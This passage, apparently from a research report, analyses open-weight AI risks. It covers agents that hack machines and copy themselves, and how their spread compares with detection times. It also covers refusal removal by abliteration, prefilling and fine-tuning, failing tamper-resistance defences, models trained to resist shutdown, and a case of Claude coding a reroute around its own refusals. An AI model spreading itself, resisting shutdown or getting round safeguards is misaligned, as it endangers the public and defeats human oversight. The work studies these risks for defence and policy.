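In a separate series, the largest Qwen model's success rate fell from 19% on the first target to 9% on the second and 6% on the third. With one attempt at each and no refusals, the chance of getting through all three would be about 1 in 1,000, but it is much higher for an agent that can keep trying.

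The targets were also easy to break into. Each had one simple flaw and no defences, and kept a password where real websites rarely do. Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* quotes Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security, comparing such test environments to "soft jelly". He is right about these targets, although agents running OpenAI's models have since broken into Hugging Face's real servers.

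Two later projects addressed the shortage of computing power. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 467* that researchers from the University of Toronto and other institutions built a prototype computer virus that runs AI models on the GPUs of the machines it takes over and uses those models to work out how to infect more machines. Zhou and Freeman found that GLM-5.2 and stronger models could complete the whole process in simplified tests. These tests left out some security steps, Reuters reported in *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, published in The Straits Times.

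Models with 30 billion weights or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when they had to combine them. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 on this by the end of 2026, if they keep improving at their past rate. Critics cited by The Dispute Index object that the controlling model did not run on the hijacked devices. If so, the experiments showed an agent spreading software to cheap devices, but not whether a model running on those devices could do the same.

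Ciaran Martin, the former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, saw "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" in the post, according to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026). Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, thought it reasonable to consider the scenario but warned against treating it as a prediction.

### Moving the file

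The time needed to transfer a copy depends on the file size and the speed of the slower end of the connection. The times below assume 4 bits per weight and a connection carrying no other traffic.

| Connection speed | 9 billion weights (4.5 GB) | 120 billion weights (60 GB) | 1 trillion weights (500 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 megabits per second | 30 minutes | 6.7 hours | 2.3 days |
| 100 megabits per second | 6 minutes | 80 minutes | 11 hours |
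| 1 gigabit per second | 36 seconds | 8 minutes | 67 minutes |
| 10 gigabits per second | 4 seconds | 48 seconds | 7 minutes |

Palisade's agents moved about 119 gigabytes for the largest Qwen model, because they used a less compressed version. Each replication took 30 to 60 minutes. Moving that much data within an hour requires an average speed of at least about 264 megabits per second. Over a home connection that uploads at 20 megabits per second, the same file would take 13 hours.

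O'Reilly thinks an agent would be noticed if it sent 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every new machine it copied itself to. An expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* made the same objection and thought it was not currently feasible for a model as powerful as Mythos to copy itself this way.

The chance that someone notices the transfer depends on where it happens. A software firm that seldom sends out large files has a good chance of noticing 500 gigabytes leaving overnight. A company that hosts AI models moves such files routinely, and a new program using its chips looks much like a customer's. But the company bills people for those chips, so somebody should eventually ask who is using them. Nobody may be monitoring a home computer or a television box, but these devices can run only small models.

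The agent can also have the new machine download the model from a public site instead of sending the file itself. In some of Palisade's runs, agents used Hugging Face this way, though nobody had suggested it. The copy then comes from a reputable site, and the first machine sends out almost no data.

If an attacker has altered the weights, this shortcut would give the new machine the developer's original model unless the attacker had also published the altered version. An abliterated model is easy to get this way because thousands are already online. If the attacker had put the hostile goal in the instructions instead, the agent would only need to send a page of text.

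### When defenders respond

A population of copies grows only if the average copy produces more than one other before somebody removes it. A copy that makes $k$ attempts, each with a probability $p$ of success, produces $kp$ new copies on average. Four attempts would be enough at the smaller Qwen model's 33% success rate, while a 6% rate would require 17.

Even 17 attempts of an hour each would take less than a day. Air and colleagues compare their agents' speed with the median of 10 days that companies take to detect an intrusion, according to the security firm Mandiant. That comparison favours the agent, because ordinary intruders try to avoid notice and don't usually start a large model on the victim's chips. The calculation also assumes there is always another suitable machine to attack.

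Palisade's online simulator also assumes an unlimited supply of targets. Using the measured speeds and success rates, it projects 13,000 copies in 12 hours for an agent running Opus. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*, the researchers call this an upper limit and expect strong defences to stop most attempts immediately.

When copies run in many places, nobody can switch them all off at once. Cloud companies can shut down servers they rent out, but they can't control a computer in someone's house. SentinelLABS could not classify the networks of 16% to 19% of the machines in its survey, depending on the method, so even finding someone to notify can be difficult.

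Defenders can slow the whole population by repairing the flaw that the copies use to get in. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) points out that copying a file exactly produces replication without evolution. Defenders who capture one copy of an altered model therefore know what the others look like.

No experiment has yet shown how an agent that copies itself would fare against people trying to stop it. Nobody was defending Palisade's targets or AISI's simulated networks. An agent that gets through an undefended network in three hours may fail quickly when someone changes the passwords and disconnects the machine it is using.

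An attacker can make up for many of these weaknesses by staying involved. He can pay for the first server, choose the targets, restart an agent that gets stuck and rent another machine when a cloud company closes his account. The expert in Live Science considered it more realistic, for now, that criminals would use agents in this way to speed up what they already do.

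## Defences against modification, before and after release

A developer has to protect a model before publishing it. Anyone running a private copy can leave out the filters around it, so any protection has to be in the weights, and an attacker has unlimited time to remove it. Casper and colleagues accept that enough further training will defeat any model's safeguards. They therefore treat tamper resistance, which is how well safeguards survive deliberate changes to the weights, as a matter of making an attack take more effort than it is worth.

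### Training against a simulated attacker

In ordinary safety training, developers adjust the weights until the model behaves well. In tamper-resistant training, they look for weights that will still behave well after somebody else has trained them. This is a problem with two levels, because the developer has to choose the weights while allowing for what the attacker will then do to them:

$$\max_{\theta}\ \min_{A\in\mathcal{A}}\ L_h\big(A(\theta)\big)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad L_c(\theta)\le c$$

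Here $\theta$ is the set of weights the developer releases. An attack $A$ turns them into altered weights $A(\theta)$, and $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of attacks the developer wants to resist. The harmful loss $L_h$ is the model's average loss on harmful requests paired with answers that fulfil them, so it is high when the model is unlikely to give such answers. The capability loss $L_c$ is the average loss on ordinary tasks, and $c$ is the highest capability loss the developer will tolerate. The attacker picks the attack that lowers the harmful loss most, and the developer wants weights for which the harmful loss stays high even after that attack.

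In the earlier example, the coding assistant's loss on a password-stealing program started at about 4.6, and fine-tuning lowered it to 0.1. A perfect defence would keep the loss near 4.6 after the same fine-tuning. The condition on $L_c$ matters because a model with random weights would also have a high harmful loss but would be useless.

Another defence, which researchers call self-destruction, exploits the attacker's need for the altered model to stay useful. Developers set up the model so that as further training lowers its loss on harmful data, its loss on general tasks rises. The attacker ends up with a model that complies with harmful requests but can't do much.

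Nobody can solve the problem exactly, since $\mathcal{A}$ would have to contain every attack anyone might try. Developers instead train against a small sample of attacks or use an indirect method. Two well-known examples from 2024 are representation noising (RepNoise), by Domenic Rosati and colleagues, and Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), by Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues. RepNoise pushes the model's internal activity on harmful answers towards random noise, to leave less information that later training could use. TAR simulates the attacker. In each round, the developer fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful answers for a few steps, measures the copy's remaining tendency to refuse, and adjusts the original weights to strengthen that tendency. A further term in the objective keeps the model's behaviour on harmless text close to what it was.

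Neither method held up well when Qi and another group of colleagues repeated the tests. A different random seed, training program or set of examples could overturn the original conclusions. Casper and colleagues write that papers introducing a defence often report that it withstands thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but the best defences have lasted several hundred training steps when other teams attacked them.

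### When the attacker keeps going

The simplest way to strengthen an attack is to continue it for longer. In *A Few Steps Further* (May 2026), Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues asked whether current defences withstand longer attacks. They reviewed fifteen methods, twelve of them from 2025 or later, and found that each assumes a limited attacker. For example, some protect the model against small changes to its weights or internal activity, and others against a short simulated attack.

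The team then applied six of the methods to four released models with 7 or 8 billion weights and attacked each combination in three versions, for a total of 72 runs. The attack was ordinary fine-tuning on harmful answers, not adapted to the defence. At 21 points in each run, an automatic judge scored the usefulness of the model's answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, and the team tested the model's general ability on 600 questions.

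All 72 models were more harmful after the attack than at release. The average increase was 0.372 and the smallest was 0.022. In the strongest version of the attack on Llama 3.1, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one at 0.528, so the defences made almost no difference. They often did little to delay the increase either. In most runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass through the examples, as it did in the undefended model.

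The results differ more when capability is included. These four cases come from the strongest version of the attack, but the harmfulness limit in the last row held in all three versions.

| Defence and model | Harmfulness after the attack | Capability at release | Capability after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine on Llama 2 | 0.393 | 0.451 | 0.537 |
| CTRAP on Zephyr | 0.521 | 0.574 | 0.501 |
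| VAA on Qwen3 | 0.241 | 0.455 | 0.255 |
| VAA on Zephyr | never above 0.069 | 0.425 | 0.378 |

Vaccine failed completely on Llama 2, since the attacked model was more harmful and more capable than the one the developer would have released. CTRAP is a self-destruction method, but it removed only a small part of Zephyr's ability. VAA did better. The attacked Qwen3 answered about a quarter of the four-option questions correctly, roughly what guessing achieves, so the attacker had more or less ruined it. On Zephyr, VAA kept harmfulness low throughout, but legitimate users would have had a less capable model. Before any attack, the defended model scored 0.425 and the undefended one 0.664.

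The defences may fail because they only flatten the harmful loss near the released weights. If a developer simulates attacks of 50 steps, but the harmful loss stays flat for 200 steps before it starts to fall, the developer's test would show a perfect defence and an attacker who took 400 steps would get through. Simulating 400 steps would not solve this, because the attacker can choose a longer attack after the developer has committed to a defence. Zloczower and colleagues propose the flat stretch as one mechanism and don't claim that every defence works this way.

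They ran each combination only once, and they didn't test RepNoise or any similar defence. Their attack was also finite, so VAA on Zephyr might have failed if the attack had continued.

### Attacks that need no training

Most of these defences assume that the attacker will fine-tune the model, which abliteration doesn't require. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026), also published in May, tests abliteration and prefilling on models protected by TAR and by SEAM, a self-destruction method. In prefilling, the attacker writes the first few words of a compliant reply and lets the model continue.

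An 8-billion-parameter Llama model protected by SEAM gave harmful answers to at most 2% of requests in each of three test sets. After abliteration, it gave them to 73%, 96% and 93%. SEAM causes harmful training to damage the model, but abliteration involves no training, so it doesn't trigger the damage. Prefilling raised the rate of harmful answers by at most nine percentage points in models of this size.

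These percentages overstate the attack's success, because the researchers tried 96 variants of the edit and counted a request as answered if any one of them worked. When they chose a single variant in advance, it succeeded on 58%, 84% and 8% of requests in the three sets. With ten chosen variants, the results were close to those for all 96.

TAR resisted abliteration better, with the modified model giving harmful answers to 26% of the requests in the first set and more than 60% in the second. For the third, the paper reports 33% in one place and 77% in another, for what it describes as the same search. TAR also lowered the model's score on a broad multiple-choice exam from 68.0% to 47.4%, whereas SEAM lowered it to 63.0%, so some of TAR's resistance may come from making the model less capable.

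Kuo and colleagues propose a repair called abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), which uses the same two-level idea with a different simulated attacker. In each training round, the developer abliterates a copy of the model, choosing the layer where the edit does the most harm. The developer then adjusts the original weights so that the same edit would leave the model worse at producing harmful answers. A second part of the objective trains the unedited model to keep refusing harmful requests. They tested ART alone and combined with TAR on an 8-billion-weight Llama model, using the first set of requests.

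| Protection | Harmful answers after fine-tuning | Harmful answers after abliteration |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond ordinary safety training | 76.6% | 99% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 83% |
| ART | 76.8% | 65% |
| TAR and ART | 43.0% | 67% |

Each method mainly helps against the attack it simulates, and ART does nothing against fine-tuning. Even with both methods, the abliterated model complies with two-thirds of requests. The 83% for TAR is far above the 26% in the team's earlier experiment on the same model and the same kind of requests, which suggests that TAR's protection depends heavily on how a developer applies it. In a small Gemma model, ART cut the success rate of abliteration from 93% to 49%, but the model began refusing 11% of harmless requests, up from none.

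### Stronger simulated attacks

If a defence fails because the simulated attacker was too weak, a developer might try a stronger one. The obstacle is cost, since TAR simulates a new attack every time it updates the model. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), from June, gets round this by using each attack many times. Its method, PATCHER, fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful answers for several hundred steps and records how far each weight has moved. That list of movements is the attack vector $\delta$. The developer then trains the model for up to 1,000 steps to minimise

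$$L_{\text{def}}(\theta)=\alpha\,L_s(\theta+\delta)+(1-\alpha)\,L_s(\theta)$$

where $L_s$ is the loss on safe answers to harmful requests. If the attack moved one weight from 0.30 to 0.50, for instance, its entry in $\delta$ is 0.20, and the model has to learn to refuse both with that 0.20 added and without it. The number $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two and was 0.5 in the main experiments. After each round, the developer simulates a new attack on the improved model, 15 times in all.

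The paper's mathematics shows why longer simulations should help. Let $\sigma$ be the relative error in the direction of the developer's updates, compared with the ideal direction for resisting the real attack. For small training steps, and leaving out smaller terms,

$$\sigma \le \eta\big(M_-T_{\text{test}} + M_+G\,(T_{\text{test}}-T_{\text{train}})\big)$$

Here $\eta$ is the size of each training step, $T_{\text{train}}$ is the number of steps in the simulated attack, and $T_{\text{test}}$ is the number in the real one. The constants $M_-$, $M_+$ and $G$ describe the shapes of the harmful and safe losses. Setting $T_{\text{train}}$ equal to $T_{\text{test}}$ removes the second term, but the first keeps growing with the length of the real attack, so the formula gives no guarantee against an attacker who keeps training. The formula gives only an upper limit on the error, and it assumes that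 the attacker uses the same data as the developer.

In the main test, on a model with 1.5 billion weights, the share of harmful answers after an attack averaged 21% with PATCHER across three sets of requests. The average was 51% with ordinary safety training and 88% with TAR, although the researchers had shortened TAR's training so that the methods used similar amounts of computation. On an 8-billion-weight Llama model, PATCHER reduced the average from 77% to 46%.

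Those figures depend on which AI model judges the answers. When the researchers rescored the answers from the main test with four other models, PATCHER still beat ordinary safety training every time, but by only 3 to 6 percentage points, compared with 30 under the original judge. A student who checked a sample by hand agreed with 108 of the original judge's 139 findings of harm, so that judge was not wildly wrong, but the size of PATCHER's advantage remains uncertain.

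The attack was also milder than the one Zloczower and colleagues used, because four-fifths of its examples were ordinary maths problems. When the researchers took the harmful examples from a different source, the averages were 48% with PATCHER and 57% without. Attackers who know about the defence can also do better by changing how the fine-tuning works, which raised the rate above 40% in several tests and above 60% in one. The researchers suggest adding more kinds of simulated attacker. That would probably help against those kinds, as ART helps against abliteration, but the developer would still have to guess what else an attacker might try.

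### Leaving knowledge out

Kuo and colleagues conclude that a robust defence would have to remove the harmful knowledge rather than train the model to withhold it. Removing knowledge after a model has learned it is difficult. Casper and colleagues report that, of the many "unlearning" methods researchers have tried, even the best have often been undone by a few dozen steps of further training. Another idea is to teach the model false beliefs about dangerous procedures, but models don't yet apply these beliefs reliably to related questions, and teaching them can disrupt other things the model knows.

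Developers can instead avoid teaching the model the material in the first place. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered text about dangerous biology out of the pretraining data and trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. An attacker would then have to supply the missing knowledge. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of adversarial fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats (roughly 2,000 books), more than ten times what earlier defences had withstood. By comparison, ten examples were enough to remove most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals.

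The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, according to Casper and colleagues, but it also removed many harmless documents. OpenAI's researchers, however, found one version of filtering ineffective on gpt-oss, and developers rarely publish enough about their filters to show why some work and others fail. A filter also has to work in every language on the internet, and the developer may not discover a mistake until the end of a long and expensive training run.

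A model may be able to look up knowledge that was filtered out of its training data. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still answer questions about biological threats when the prompt contained a textbook or paper with the answer, and most agents can search the web. Experts usually search better than beginners, so a model without background knowledge might make poor use of what it finds, but Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

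The attack may also cost little. Casper and colleagues point out that even thousands of steps of fine-tuning might take minutes and cost tens of dollars. The harder part would be finding good text to train on, and nobody knows how hard that is. It may be very hard for specialised biology, because experts don't usually publish their knowledge in a form convenient for training.

### Why an aim is harder to leave out

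Filtering training data works best on whole fields of science or engineering. Casper and colleagues find that it gives no lasting protection against general tendencies such as toxicity or a willingness to answer harmful requests. It is therefore a poor defence against an attacker who trains a model to resist shutdown, because leaving out any field of study would not prevent this.

To write a useful manual on a specialised subject, a model needs thousands of facts that it can't easily work out for itself. But to avoid being switched off, it needs to understand that a program can stop running, that people sometimes stop programs, and that some actions would prevent this. A coding assistant needs the same knowledge to restart servers, keep important processes alive and make backups. Even if a developer deleted every story about a rebellious computer from the training data, the model would still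 learn from novels, histories and biology textbooks that living things try to stay alive.

An attacker also has to supply very little. One researcher made a Qwen model power-seeking with 6,000 examples about office politics, and Hoscilowicz changed models' answers about shutdown with a short addition to the prompt. Neither had to teach the model a body of knowledge. Developers could in principle aim tamper-resistant training at such attacks, using $L_h$ to measure the loss on answers that resist shutdown. But they would have to guess which aims attackers might install, and the defences already work poorly against familiar kinds of harmful answers.

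Leaving knowledge out of the training data can still limit what a hostile model achieves. A copy that tries to spread is less dangerous if it knows nothing about breaking into computers. But hacking is among the hardest subjects to filter, because people who defend networks need much the same knowledge as attackers, and good programmers need a fair amount of it too.

### Releasing a model in stages

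Since protection inside the weights is weak, most of the risk comes from the decision to publish them. A developer can delay publication by offering the model first as a hosted service, or only to approved users, while watching for misuse. If something goes wrong at this stage, the developer can still withdraw the model. OpenAI did this in April 2025, when it reversed an update that had made GPT-4o flatter its users and encourage self-harm. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights people were downloading more than three million times a month.

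The developer can also let early users fine-tune the model on the developer's own servers. A company that sells such a service would normally block harmful training data. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer preparing an open release has a reason to allow it, because the attempts would show what people are likely to do with the weights.

Some technical measures fall between an open release and keeping the model entirely private. The developer can publish most of the network and keep the remaining layers on its own server, but attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing layers, and the two parts have to exchange data for every word the model writes. The developer can also lock the model to particular secure chips, but few people own them. A third option is to encrypt the model so that it works only on inputs the developer has encrypted, but so far this is practical only for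 models with tens of millions of weights, about a thousandth of the size of many released models. None of these measures gives users the freedom of an open release, and their protection ends when the developer publishes the full weights.

The value of a staged release depends on the tests that go with it. For a released model, these should include attacks that modify the weights, because the original model's behaviour is a poor guide to what a modified copy will do. Few developers report such tests. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading released model, gpt-oss, whose developer had published results from adversarial fine-tuning done before release.

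### Tracing altered copies

After a model is released, a developer or investigator may want to know where a particular copy came from. A hash can show that a file has changed, but not what it was before. Heritage tests are designed to trace a copy's origin by comparing its weights with those of other models. Independently trained models should be no more similar than chance would produce, while a fine-tuned copy keeps traces of its parent. Researchers have used such comparisons to reconstruct family trees of models from the weights alone.

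A developer can also plant a watermark before release, either as a distinctive response to an unusual prompt or as a faint pattern across the weights. Watermarks that depend on the software that runs the model are useless for released models, because the user can remove them. Watermarks in the weights are more durable, but those strong enough to survive modification tend to be easier to notice, and someone who notices one can try to remove it.

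A third approach, proof of training, uses cryptography to certify that a model was produced by a stated training process. This would help a firm check what it is installing, but it would not stop criminals from modifying a model for their own use.

These methods work only when an investigator can obtain the copy or query it. Tracing might have helped identify the model that the intruder installed at Prime Intellect, for example, but it can't find a copy on a private disk.

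### What hosts and the law require

Most people who want an altered model download one instead of making it, so the sites that distribute models could in theory do more than developers to limit access. But their rules cover only some altered models. Hugging Face removes models built for attacking computers, yet CBS News found more than 8,000 listings on the site under the search term "abliterated". A model that refuses nothing is not designed for any particular crime, so it is hard to apply a rule about malicious purposes to it.

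A stricter rule would also be hard to enforce. Casper and colleagues note that hosts already struggle to find the models that violate their policies, because there are so many models and new ones arrive constantly. Running a refusal test on every upload would catch abliterated models quite easily, but it would miss most backdoors and flag base models, which aren't trained to refuse. If a large site banned abliterated models, people could move to a smaller site, though casual users might not.

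The EU's AI Act focuses on a model's provider, who must document the model and meet other duties. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI models, a person who modifies somebody else's model also becomes a provider, as a rule of thumb, if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the modifier can't determine or estimate that amount, the limit is a third of $10^{23}$ operations, or a third of $10^{25}$ for a model in the highest risk category.

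Refusal removal uses far less computing power than this limit. The computing power needed to train a given model is roughly proportional to the number of tokens it processes, so if a developer trained a model on 15 trillion tokens, a modifier would have to use about 5 trillion to become a provider. Training on a hundred harmful examples of 500 tokens each, repeated ten times, uses 500,000 tokens, or one ten-millionth of that. Abliteration uses even less computing power.

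The limit sensibly spares a hospital that adapts a model to its records the paperwork required of a company that builds a new one. But it is based on how much work a modification takes, which has little to do with how dangerous the modification is. Under this test, someone who spends a few dollars removing a strong model's refusals has no provider's duties, while a university that gives the same model years of further training in a rare language might have them.

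### The 2026 dispute over open weights

In July 2026, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, came close to the performance of the leading American models at a fraction of the cost. The Axios article *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported that the Trump administration had been considering action against open models. One option was sanctions on Chinese companies accused of stealing American research through distillation, which is training a model on another model's replies. Anthropic referred to reports that some officials were also considering a ban on American companies using Chinese open models.

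Two bills introduced in Congress in 2025 would restrict AI by country of origin. Senator Josh Hawley's bill, introduced in January, would ban imports of AI technology from China. The No Adversarial AI Act, introduced in June, would generally keep federal agencies from using models developed in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. Neither bill would cover an abliterated copy of Meta's Llama, and an import ban is unlikely to deter an attacker who is already breaking the law.

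The industry replied on 24 July with an open letter, published by Microsoft (2026). Lichtenberg (2026) reported 25 signatories in *Fortune* that day, and Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 by 2 August, including OpenAI.

The letter concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. Its main argument against prohibition is that attackers will use advanced AI regardless, so defenders need comparable models to detect and study what attackers do. It adds that openness lets more people find and repair weaknesses, and that closed models can fail or be misused too. Businesses also want to control their own data and avoid depending on a single supplier.

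The break-in at Hugging Face supports the point about defenders, since the company turned to open models when closed ones refused to help. But providers of closed models could partly solve this problem by giving vetted security teams wider access. The letter's signatories also have money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and Microsoft rents out computers to run them.

Anthropic did not sign. A few days later, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a reply saying that the company had never advocated a ban and that open models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". According to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei says the company has never called for banning open-weight AI models* (2026), he wants controls on chip exports, action against distillation, and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Anthropic has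 a commercial interest because it sells access to closed models that compete with open ones, and some people had accused it of wanting a ban for that reason.

Amodei also disputed the idea that openness helps people build safeguards, and CBS News reported that he thought it at least as likely to hinder them. The 2026 experiments partly support both sides. Zloczower and Kuo could expose the weaknesses of tamper-resistant training only because they had models whose weights they could change, which is the benefit the letter describes. But they found that the safeguards mostly fail, and no one can install a better safeguard in copies that people have already downloaded.

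Neither side supports a general ban, so their stated positions are closer than the argument suggests. The difficulty is what should happen when a model fails a compulsory test. The provider of a closed model could add filters, restrict its customers and try again. The developer of an open model can't rely on these measures, so if the model has dangerous capabilities, the test would amount to a ban on publishing the weights unless someone finds a defence that lasts. Testing only the model's original behaviour would avoid this conflict, but an attacker could undo that behaviour in a few minutes.

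## How the risk compares with engineered pathogens

People compare altered AI models with engineered pathogens in two ways that are easy to confuse. An altered model could give somebody advice on making a pathogen, and the resulting disease would cause the deaths. Or the model could itself behave like a pathogen if somebody released it, it copied itself from machine to machine, and nobody could recall it.

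Evidence about one of these dangers is of little use in assessing the other. A model that knows a lot about virology may be unable to break into a server, and the agent that copied itself through four countries in Palisade's experiment did not need any knowledge of biology.

### Help for someone who wants to kill

*Dark Speculation* (2025) summarises an argument by Holden Karnofsky, who writes about AI risk, that hardly anyone has both the skills and the motive to make a biological weapon. He argues that AI could change this by giving the skills to people who already have the motive.

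In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) cite an estimate that 30,000 people have the talent, training and access to create new pathogens. They expect AI assistants to multiply that number, and the risk with it, by orders of magnitude. If one capable person in a million would go through with an attack, an increase from 30,000 capable people to 3 million would raise the expected number of attackers from 0.03 to 3.

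This reasoning assumes that newly capable people would be as restrained as trained scientists, which is probably too optimistic. It also assumes that a chatbot can supply whatever an untrained person lacks, which early studies gave little support for. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a US national commission on biotechnology concluded in late 2024 that AI models did not meaningfully increase the risk of biological weapons beyond existing sources of information. The same paper warns that findings about old models are weak evidence about later ones. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) reports no known credible claim that a model had suggested a new route to such a weapon, so it treats AI mainly as something that could make known routes easier.

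### What a release adds

If a criminal can get the same help from a search engine, publishing a model that offers it changes little. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, therefore ask for the marginal risk of a release, meaning how much it increases the risk of intentional misuse beyond what closed models and older technologies already allow. For a harm $H$ over a given period, this can be written as

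$$M = P(H\mid\text{release}) - P(H\mid\text{no release})$$

A developer who tests only the new model cannot tell how much risk its release adds, because the tests do not measure the risk that would exist without it. Kapoor and colleagues looked at research on seven kinds of misuse, including biological weapons and cyberattacks, and found that most studies had not clearly assessed this added risk. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) sets out their framework in six steps. Researchers specify the threat, examine the risk and the defences that would exist without open models, and then estimate how much risk a release adds, how hard that added risk would be to defend against, and how uncertain the answer is. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) found that most evaluations still lacked a systematic comparison of this kind.

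Judging releases one at a time by their marginal risk can be misleading, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. If ten developers in turn publish models that each add 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a disaster, each can truthfully call its own contribution tiny, but together they add a full percentage point.

The baseline can also fall. When providers of hosted models block more questions about biology, criminals get less help from those models, so a released model with the same ability adds more risk than it did before.

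### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous a determined attacker could make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who couldn't build such a model from scratch but had technical expertise, specialised data and millions of dollars' worth of computing time. The researchers played this attacker themselves, using the larger of the two gpt-oss models.

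The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero without lowering its score on a test of difficult science questions. They then trained it further in biology, with access to a web browser, and separately in cybersecurity, using 264 hacking puzzles. For comparison, they tested a version of OpenAI's o3 that did not refuse biology questions, along with released models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

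The biology training worked, partly because the model no longer refused and partly because it had become more capable. The model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own tests and did worse on the others. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On four further tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 and scored roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's R1 with a browser. OpenAI had already judged o3 below its "High" level, at which a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

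The cybersecurity training achieved very little. Scores on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, possibly by chance, and remained below o3's. No model could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints. The researchers estimated that the altered model would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve 75% of them. The original model hadn't refused hacking tasks, so removing refusals didn't help, and most of the altered model's failures came from general weaknesses such as managing time badly and giving up too soon. Agents have become much better at long tasks since then, so these results are probably more out of date than the biology results.

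Wallace and colleagues gave malicious training to gpt-oss but not to the other released models. Training those models the same way would probably have narrowed the gap between them and gpt-oss, which supports the conclusion that the release added little. But a real attacker might have made gpt-oss more capable than they did, because their training data was limited, their scaffolds were simple, and they did not try restoring the biology text that OpenAI had filtered out of pretraining. The tests involved answering questions rather than working in a laboratory, and OpenAI was evaluating its own model.

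The team concluded that the marginal risk was small, which contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights. The team also advised developers to consider a model's absolute risk as well as its marginal risk.

### A trial in a real laboratory

A model's high score on a biology test doesn't show that it can help a beginner do laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet without AI.

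The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the work of producing a virus, and received no instruction except in safety. The staff who assessed the results did not know which participants had used AI.

The main outcome was whether people completed the three central tasks. Four people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%), and the difference was not statistically significant.

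So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without, but only 6.6% of the internet group succeeded. Doubling the odds of success would have raised that rate to about 12%, and a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting such an increase. The result therefore counts against a very large benefit but doesn't rule out a doubling of the odds.

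Other measures favoured the AI group. It had the higher success rate in four of the five tasks, and for 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, more of its members got that far. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers pooled the results in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had registered in advance.

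Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The models often gave wrong details in one task, which a beginner may not know enough to notice. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Over the eight weeks, the AI group came to see the models as less helpful, while the group without AI became more convinced that AI would have helped.

The trial is relevant to altered models because the companies' safety classifiers, which normally block dangerous questions and answers, were switched off. But it used models from mid-2025. If released models trail hosted ones by only a few months, as Epoch AI estimates, the best released models are now probably stronger than those the participants used. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate, particularly for models with better tools built around them.

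In other respects the trial was easier than a real attempt. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, and they did not have to combine their separate results into one working process. A terrorist would have to solve those problems too, probably without attracting attention.

### What Anthropic found on its own service

Tests and trials cannot show who is looking for this kind of help. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published in September 2026, describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could support developing biological weapons. The company does not claim that any of them intended harm. The same research could lead to vaccines or medicines, and much of it was part of state-supported programmes.

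One case shows why a baseline has to include other companies' models. A platform that evaded Anthropic's regional restrictions served dozens of life-science researchers, some of them connected with military institutions. When Claude refused a request, the platform sent it to a more permissive competitor. Claude wrote much of the code for this rerouting because the developer had described the problem as excessive refusals. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days.

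In another case, the safeguards pushed a researcher onto Anthropic's weakest models, which Anthropic thinks gave mainly clerical help. Another user got Claude Opus 5 to draft an entire grant application in about an hour. The classifiers did not block it because the proposal was explicitly about weakening a virus, although the knowledge could also help someone strengthen one.

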